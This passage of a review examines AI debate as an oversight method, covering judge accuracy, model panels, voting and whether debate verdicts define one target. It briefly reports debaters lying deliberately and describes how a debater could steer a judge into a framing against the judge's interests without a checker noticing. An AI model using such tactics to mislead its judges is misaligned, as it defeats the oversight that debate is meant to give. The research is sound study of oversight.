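The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The debate group in the second row finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group. With 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the protocols were equally good. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

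For the third row, Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate changes the general belief behind an answer. After a debate about policy on supersonic flights, for instance, they might ask what kind of flight was involved in an accident in 2000. They think the benefit carried over, because accuracy was almost the same as on the debated questions. But the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better, and the third row's accuracy of 58.4% wasn't significantly above chance.

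### Why starting accuracy matters

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, compares human and model judges who started from very different positions, because the models already knew most of the answers. To make the models more like the human judges, the researchers also ran the experiment with a true or false general belief written into each model's instructions. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after debate.

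| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

When judges had no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2's gain was significant (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not significant (p = 0.068), but the model also lost accuracy after consultancies, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041).

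Judges who start with high accuracy have few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. Let $a$ be accuracy before the debate, $h$ the share of right answers that judges abandon and $c$ the share of wrong answers that they correct. Accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)c.$$

If people and Claude Sonnet 4 both abandoned 14% of their right answers and corrected 37.5% of their wrong ones after a debate, people's accuracy would rise from 41.3% to 57.5% and Claude Sonnet 4's would fall from 85.3% to 78.9%, almost exactly as observed. The real rates may have been different, but the opposite changes in accuracy don't show that people are better at learning from debates. GPT-5.2 must have responded differently, because the same rates would have lowered its accuracy.

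Assigning beliefs to the model judges brought their starting accuracy close to that of people, and two of the five models then improved significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points, about as much as people did. But telling a model to hold a false belief probably doesn't remove its knowledge of the truth. The instructions were to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of the changes may reflect how each model balanced these two instructions. Among judges with a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%.

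The researchers also tried to give beliefs to three small open models. They used personas with demographic details and a method called persona capping, which directly alters a model's internal activity. Debate didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of these models. Even without an assigned belief, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates, which is no better than chance.

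### Voting and discussion among people

A panel can combine its members' verdicts in several ways. In independent voting, each judge decides alone and the majority wins. In confidence-weighted voting, a more confident judge's vote counts for more, so one judge who is 90% confident can outvote two who are 40% confident. In deliberation, the judges discuss the debate before giving their final answers, and the rules may require them to agree.

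To test voting among human judges, Carro and colleagues grouped individual answers they had already collected. Independent voting raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them, and weighted voting raised it from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both). The percentages imply 72 groups, so weighted voting produced only two more correct answers than independent voting.

These gains are larger than the individual gains partly because of how majorities work. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

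$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

The people whose answers went into the votes were right about 47% of the time before the debates and 61% afterwards, a gain of 13 or 14 points. Applying the formula to these figures gives 46% and 66% for panels, a gain of about 20 points, which is close to what the researchers observed.

Confidence weighting helps only if confident judges are right more often. In this study, judges were right 74% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 75, compared with 61% overall.

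Talking to one another didn't improve people's accuracy beyond what they had gained from the debate. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. People who discussed the question with two models improved by three percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

### Panels of models

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of model judges, assigning a true general belief to some judges and a false one to the rest. Every debate went to one panel with a majority of true believers and another with a majority of false believers, split two to one or four to three. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while mixed panels drew on five models and their judges had different demographic personas.

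A panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had an accuracy of 53.8% after the debates with independent voting and 55.3% with weighted voting, neither a significant gain. Accuracy stayed at about 50% when the judges held a discussion without having to agree, but fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022) when they had to reach a consensus.

Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. This result is weak evidence about large panels in general, because the design fixed which belief had the majority. If every judge had voted for its assigned belief, each type of panel would have been right half the time overall, whatever its size.

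Judges also conformed strongly to the majority during discussion. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the majority. When the panel had to agree, these figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. The next table shows how often minority judges with a true belief abandoned the right answer during discussion, and how often those with a false belief adopted it.

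| Panel | Abandoned the right answer | Adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, minority judges gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, even though in panels of three those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. In mixed panels, minority judges gave up wrong answers more readily. The difference between uniform and mixed panels was statistically significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21).

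Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in uniform panels, which would count against the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Their other explanation is that the judges held on to false beliefs more firmly than to true ones. The instructions may have caused this, since a model has to ignore some of its knowledge to play a judge with a false belief.

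Discussion improved the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The researchers varied the judges' models and personas together, so we can't tell which was responsible for the improvement. They also didn't test mixed panels that voted without discussion, so we don't know whether the judges needed to talk.

There is little other evidence on panels of models. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used six judges, two copies of each of three models, and reports that a panel was more reliable than a single judge, but it checked this on only six debates.

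### Which errors a panel removes

A panel removes errors that differ from one judge to the next. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, the average error of $n$ judges has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With independent errors ($\rho = 0$), seven judges cut the variance to a seventh of the original. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges cut it to 67% and seven to 57%, and adding more judges can't bring it below 50%. A bias that shifts every judge in the same direction doesn't appear in this formula, because averaging leaves it unchanged.

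Copies of one model with the same assigned belief are an extreme case, because they read the same transcript with nearly the same instructions, and the researchers used a setting that removes most randomness from the model's answers. A panel of seven may therefore contain little more than two opinions, one counted four times and the other three.

The choice of judges largely determines the verdict. In the consensus experiment, uniform panels with two true believers had a majority for the right answer after 93% of the debates. The overall average implies that panels with only one true believer did so after about 5%. Both kinds of panel read the same debates and differed only in the belief assigned to one of the three judges.

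## Whether a debate verdict defines a single target

A developer who defines the right answer as whatever a panel of judges concludes has to specify the panel, because changing one judge can reverse the majority. The developer also has to specify the speaking order, the advocates and everything else that has changed verdicts in these experiments.

### What determinacy requires

A debate-defined target depends on at least five things: the question $q$, the protocol $\pi$, the judge pool $J$, the advocates $A$ and the information $I$ that the judge has. Sessions also vary by chance, so it makes sense to define the target as the verdict that would be most common if the session were run many times:

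$$T(q;\pi,J,A,I)=\arg\max_{a}\,\Pr(\text{verdict}=a \mid q,\pi,J,A,I).$$

Call one choice of $(\pi,J,A,I)$ a specification $s$, and let $S$ be the set of all reasonable specifications. The target for $q$ is determinate if

$$T(q;s)=T(q;s')\quad\text{for all } s,s'\in S.$$

How many questions are determinate depends on which specifications count as reasonable. Every question is determinate if $S$ contains only one specification, and hardly any are if $S$ includes judges who toss a coin. A developer can exclude judges who do badly on questions with known answers, or protocols that leave judges confused. But excluding a specification because it gives an unwelcome answer to $q$ would make the definition circular.

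A debate can define a single verdict for one question but not for another. Every reasonable way of specifying the debate might lead to the verdict that Eddie and Teena went looking for uranium, while Carol and Dan still disagree about the flat. If both advocates always argued as well as possible, the definition wouldn't need to specify them, but real debaters don't always do that, so it does.

Debate can define a single target that is wrong, if every specification of the debate leads to the same mistake. It can also fail to define a single target for a question that has one right answer, if some reasonable specifications lead to that answer and others don't.

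### How far apart two accurate pools can be

Suppose two pools judge the same two-option questions, with one verdict per question from each. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, both at least 50%, the share $d$ of questions on which they disagree satisfies

$$|a-b| \le d \le 2-a-b.$$

The lower limit applies when the weaker pool fails on every question that the stronger one fails on, plus some others. The upper limit applies when they never fail on the same question. In Khan and colleagues' debates, people were 88% accurate and GPT-4-Turbo 76%, so their verdicts must differ on between 12% and 36% of the questions. If their errors were independent, the figure would be

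$$0.88\times0.24+0.12\times0.76\approx 30\%.$$

The limits correspond to about 6 and 17 disagreements on the 47 questions in that experiment. Two pools that are both 75% accurate could disagree on anywhere from none to half of the questions.

These limits hold only if both pools judged the same questions. The people who answered directly in the same study, with 60% accuracy, answered a different set of questions, so their accuracy puts no limit on how often they would have agreed with the people who heard debates. Accuracy also limits agreement less when questions have more than two options, because two pools that fail on the same quarter of four-option questions could still pick different wrong answers every time.

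Verdicts can differ even under the same protocol. When Michael and colleagues repeated human debates on the same question with a new judge, the verdicts differed in roughly 30% of pairs. A similar rate of disagreement between two protocols would therefore not be evidence that the protocols have different targets.

### The case for plain error

The simplest explanation of the variation is that each question has a right answer and some sessions miss it. The inequality above supports this view because the upper limit on disagreement shrinks as accuracy rises. Two procedures that are both 97% accurate can't disagree on more than 6% of questions, however different their rules are. If better judges and debaters keep bringing verdicts closer to the answer key, the verdicts from different procedures must also converge.

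On the story questions, verdicts do seem to move toward the correct answer as judging and debating improve. Accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates rose both when judgements were pooled and when debaters were more persuasive, and most of the mistakes that researchers tagged were ordinary ones, such as a missing quote. Some weak judges gain nothing from better debaters, but if they can't follow an argument, their verdicts are poor evidence of what it establishes.

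This is a good case for the questions in these experiments. Whether it extends to other questions depends on how researchers chose them.

### What the filters remove

In the story experiments, researchers removed ambiguous questions before any debates. Michael and colleagues required unanimous agreement among the untimed readers, who numbered three for about 59% of the questions and five for the rest.

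An invented example shows how strong this filter is. Suppose that 20% of the questions in a collection divide competent readers evenly between two answers, and that on the other 80%, 95% of readers prefer the same answer. Three readers agree unanimously on an evenly divided question a quarter of the time, and on one of the clearer questions about 86% of the time. The share of divided questions among those that survive is

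$$\frac{0.20\times0.25}{0.20\times0.25+0.80\times0.86}\approx 7\%.$$

With five readers, it falls to about 2%. Khan and colleagues' filter was stricter still.

Researchers filtered the questions because ambiguous ones add noise to a measurement of accuracy, and wrong answer keys add more. But the filter selects questions on which people who have all the information already agree. High accuracy on those questions shows that debate can recover an agreed answer for a judge who hasn't read the story. It provides almost no evidence about what debate does when informed people disagree. Michael and colleagues list political and ethical issues among those where debate might work differently.

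Some doubtful questions survived anyway. Debaters rated the keyed answer fully arguable 10% of the time and closer to wrong than right another 3% of the time. They may have exaggerated the ambiguity, since they had just argued about the question, half of them against the keyed answer. But the error tags also suggest that some questions were doubtful. Of the roughly 24 wrong verdicts in human debates, about three involved a bad question or a plainly wrong key, four involved a judge who misread the question, and two involved a dispute over slight differences in meaning.

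### Guessing what the writer marked

Michael and colleagues had their judges guess which answer the question writer had marked, which gives them a single target even when the question alone does not define one. Readers may never agree on the mood of a story, but there is a fact about which answer the writer marked. Without the writer's answer as the target, two judges who resolve the ambiguity differently have no common fact to be right or wrong about.

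The instruction also replaced another reasonable one from the 2018 proposal, that a judge should vote against any debater caught in a lie. That rule assumed a good debater would never need to lie. Michael and colleagues dropped it because their debaters sometimes misread the story. In one debate, the honest side lied on purpose, thinking it would help. If a debater defending the keyed answer is caught saying something false, a judge who follows the 2018 rule should vote for the other side. A judge who is guessing the key may decide that the debater made a careless mistake and still has the better answer. The judges can therefore reach different verdicts even though both have read the transcript correctly and followed their instructions. Exposed falsehoods by the honest debater contributed to 8% of the wrong verdicts, or about two debates, so this conflict wouldn't arise often on such questions.

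Michael and colleagues note that in a deployed system, where no writer has marked an answer, the debaters would have to know the judge's situation and values, infer them or ask. Letting debaters question the judge before they commit to an answer would give many vague questions a definite answer for that judge, but it would also create a new way to cheat. A debater could talk the judge into a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. The verdict might then follow from that framing, so someone checking only the final argument wouldn't find the fault.

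### Debates on questions without an answer key

Few researchers have run debates on questions that have no answer key. The main example is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, in which Carro and colleagues (2025) collected 300 subjective questions. Of these, 250 came from two sets of moral scenarios and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged every session.

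Before the debates, Carro and colleagues (2025) asked each of the four debater models for its view several times, then reworded the question and asked again. They dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after the rewording, which left 145 questions. They needed stable views to test whether models argue better for what they believe. But this is another filter that removes questions without a firm answer. Many of the remaining questions aren't real dilemmas. In one, a personal trainer decides whether to claim qualifications he doesn't have, and in another, a shopper decides whether to mock a stranger's height.

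Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, two per question, with each model opening one. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145, and more than about 161 wins would be unlikely by chance. The second speaker won significantly more than half in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The second speaker's advantage may come from having the last word, which is the obvious explanation, but it may also come from how the sides were assigned. The first speaker chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge as someone who would reject the model's own view. Models often switched sides to suit this description, although the real judge never received it and had instructions to be objective. The first speaker therefore often defended a position it would normally reject, and left its opponent with the one that most models, perhaps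 including the judge, find more natural. Having each model open once doesn't fix this, because if both models choose the same side when they open, each will defend the other side when it speaks second.

Whatever the cause of the advantage, verdicts in the sequential format depended on who spoke first or who chose a side. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates on questions with an answer key. Order may matter more when the evidence doesn't settle the question, though the two studies also used different models. The format also affected the debaters' ratings. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly equal Elo ratings in sequential debates (−60 and −54), but GPT-4o was 53 points ahead in simultaneous ones.

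The judge was fairly consistent otherwise. The table shows the average share of a question's verdicts that went to the more common answer. The last column gives the calculated score for a judge who tossed a coin, which is above 50% because one answer usually gets more verdicts by chance.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Share for the more common answer | Coin-tossing judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
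| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Changing the debaters, the sides they defended and the order of the answers usually did not affect the verdict. Consultancy verdicts were less stable, as expected when the judge hears only one side and that side changes between sessions. Carro and colleagues (2025) think the judge's prior beliefs explain much of the stability, but easy questions could explain it equally well. They measured only the debaters' beliefs, not the judge's answers without a debate, so their results don't show how often the debates changed those answers.

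Stable verdicts from a single judge model are no evidence that another judge would agree. In Carro and colleagues (2026), copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that were assigned opposite beliefs moved further apart after reading the same debates. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among copies assigned the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those assigned the false one.

The 2025 study also found a small conflict between two ways of judging arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku more often sided with models that defended their own beliefs. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Rewarding debate wins and rewarding good arguments could therefore train a model in different directions. The judges differed in both model and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the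 conflict.

### Can an ideal judge settle it?

A natural response is to define the target as the verdict of an ideal judge instead of an actual one. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell consider defining the right answer as what a person would say if they had no biases, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy, and treat debate as a way to approximate it.

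Irving and Askell doubt that the idea is well defined for people. Human moral judgement comes from a messy mixture of processes in the brain, and removing the biases would not reveal a perfectly rational reasoner underneath. They also expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing about which actions are good, even at reflective equilibrium. Some answers are correct only within a particular community. In a trust game, for example, one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. One community may expect at least half back, and another may not.

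Irving and Askell think debate may correct the biases of strong judges and worsen those of weak ones, which is a reason to select able judges. But they say people will disagree even apart from differences in the quality of their answers, so a developer who has found able judges still has to decide whose values count. They mostly discuss the values of one person, because they think even that problem is hard enough.

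Philosophers had already found a problem in the case of one person. On a full-information account of well-being, what is good for someone is what they would want for themselves if they knew everything relevant, including what each possible life is like to live. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that there may be no single point of view from which someone could have all this knowledge. Someone can't know at first hand what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community, unaware of the alternatives, while also being aware of them. If they try out the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how they experience the later ones, and their final ranking may depend on the order in which they tried them.

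Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), objected that how a life strikes someone depends on their character. A timid person and a bold one can learn the same facts about life at sea and respond differently. Someone changed enough to appreciate every possible life might be so unlike their original self that it is unclear why the changed person's preferences should decide what is good for the original one.

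Both objections carry over to debate. The order in which a judge learns things depends on the protocol and on what the advocates choose to say, and a long enough debate might change what the judge cares about. For example, two judges may learn the same facts about life at sea, but the one who hears about the loneliness first may never warm to the freedom, while the one who hears about the freedom first may think it worth the loneliness.

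Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, considers the broader view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value. He had been inclined to accept it, but worries that it is circular, indeterminate and too passive. He doubts that it provides one privileged standard unless we make strong assumptions about how idealised people would turn out. He still accepts the more modest claims that people can be mistaken about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give the conclusions of various processes or hypothetical people.

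If Carol and Dan disagree about the flat, a developer who held a second debate about which of them is the better judge would face the same circularity. Someone has to judge that debate too, and Carol and Dan may each favour a judge like themselves.

These arguments apply mainly to questions about what is good or worth choosing. The answer to a factual question, such as where Eddie went on his hike, doesn't depend on anybody's idealised preferences. But many practical questions involve both facts and values, and Irving and Askell think the two can't be cleanly separated when training a model.

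### Convergence, stipulation and permissible answers

One reply is that verdicts under different reasonable specifications will converge as conditions improve. The order of presentation matters less if the judge can reread, and a longer debate gives each side time to raise what the other left out. This is plausible for many questions, but it is an empirical prediction, the kind of strong assumption that Carlsmith says the ideal needs. The evidence for it comes from questions chosen because informed readers agreed. Judges could also converge because they share a bias.

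Another reply is to choose one procedure and accept its verdicts, as the law does. Michael and colleagues compare debate with the adversarial trials of Britain and the United States, in which each side's lawyer presents the best case for a client. In an inquisitorial system, a neutral magistrate investigates and presents the evidence. The two systems could reach different verdicts on the same case, and each country accepts the verdicts of its own system. Critics of adversarial trials say that the lawyers' skill and money influence the outcome. Using the same model on both sides removes much of that problem in AI debate.

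Stipulating a procedure produces a single target, but that target then depends on every detail of the procedure, even those nobody would defend as important, such as which debater speaks second. Stipulation also doesn't explain why someone who would have chosen another procedure should accept the result. A court can declare its verdict binding without claiming that the defendant did it. But a developer who trains a model on verdicts usually wants the model's answers to be right, so it isn't enough for the verdicts to be binding.

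The last reply gives up on a single answer and accepts a set. Define the permissible answers to $q$ as

$$P(q)=\{\,T(q;s) : s\in S\,\}.$$

The target is determinate if the set has one member, but if it has several, a reasonable procedure supports each one. With ten holiday destinations, for example, the debates might rule out seven under every specification and leave three. With two options, the set may contain both, in which case the developer learns only that the choice depends on the specification. A single eccentric specification can add answers to the set, so in practice one might count only answers that a good share of specifications support.

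This fits what Irving and Askell recommend when people disagree. A system that recognises the disagreement can look for an action that everyone finds acceptable, hand the decision back for more discussion, or do nothing. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, but not always, since a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve left or right. Finding the set is also a lot of work, because the developer has to run many specifications on each question, and a reward based on one debate can't show whether another debate would have reached the opposite verdict.

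### A crossed experiment

Experiments could partly settle whether verdicts vary because of noise, error or a shifting target. They would need to test the same questions under every combination of protocol and judge pool, with at least two sessions per combination. Khan and colleagues used several protocols and judge pools but reported accuracies and win rates, which don't show which judges agreed with each other.

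The analysis compares disagreement between conditions with disagreement on repetition. Suppose the first pool chooses answer A to some question with probability $p$ and the second pool with probability $r$. Two verdicts from different pools disagree with probability $p(1-r)+r(1-p)$. Two verdicts from the same pool disagree, on average across the pools, with probability $p(1-p)+r(1-r)$. Subtracting gives

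$$[\,p(1-r)+r(1-p)\,]-[\,p(1-p)+r(1-r)\,]=(p-r)^2.$$

If the pools differ only by chance, $p=r$ and the excess is zero, however noisy the judges are. If $p$ is 0.8 and $r$ is 0.3, verdicts from different pools disagree 62% of the time, and verdicts from the same pool disagree 37% of the time on average. The excess is the difference, 25 percentage points, which equals $(p-r)^2$. The same subtraction can be used to compare two protocols judged by one pool.

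An excess rules out pure noise, but it doesn't show whether a pool of judges makes more mistakes or has a different target. To tell these apart, the experiment needs questions with a reliable answer key, questions about values, and two levels of debater skill. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Share of pairs that disagree | Questions with a key | Questions about values |
|---|---|---|
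| Ordinary debaters, same pool | 20% | 20% |
| Ordinary debaters, different pools | 29% | 29% |
| Stronger debaters, same pool | 10% | 10% |
| Stronger debaters, different pools | 11% | 35% |

With ordinary debaters, questions with a key and value questions both have an excess of nine points, which corresponds to a typical gap of 30 points between the pools' probabilities. With stronger debaters, the excess on questions with a key falls to one point. If the key also shows that the pool whose verdicts changed had been getting those questions wrong, that pool's errors caused the original gap. On the value questions, repeated sessions agree more often, but the excess between pools rises to 25 points. Better arguments have made each pool more certain of its own answer, which is the expected result if debaters steer towards the considerations on which each pool's judgement is decisive.

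Experimenters should assign debaters' sides at random, so that the effect of speaking second isn't confused with the effect of choosing a side. Some judges from each pool should read identical transcripts, to separate differences between judges from differences between debates. No judge should see the same question twice. Unlike Khan and colleagues, experimenters shouldn't select judges for agreeing with one another.

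Each question needs 16 verdicts to cover two pools, two protocols, two levels of debater skill and two repetitions, so 200 questions of each kind need 6,400. Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions in about six months. AI debaters would save most of the work, but people would still have to supply the human verdicts. The sample couldn't be much smaller, because with one pair of verdicts per question for each comparison, a nine-point excess measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about four points.

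A persistent gap on the value questions could still come from a bias that no argument removes, and experimenters can't rule this out without an answer key. They can test whether an incomplete question contributed to the gap by having judges write down how they understand the question before the debate, then making it more specific and running the sessions again. If Carol and Dan agree about the flat once they know the tenant's salary and place of work, the original question was incomplete. If they still disagree about whether a short walk to work is worth the rent, a developer who wants one answer has to choose between them.
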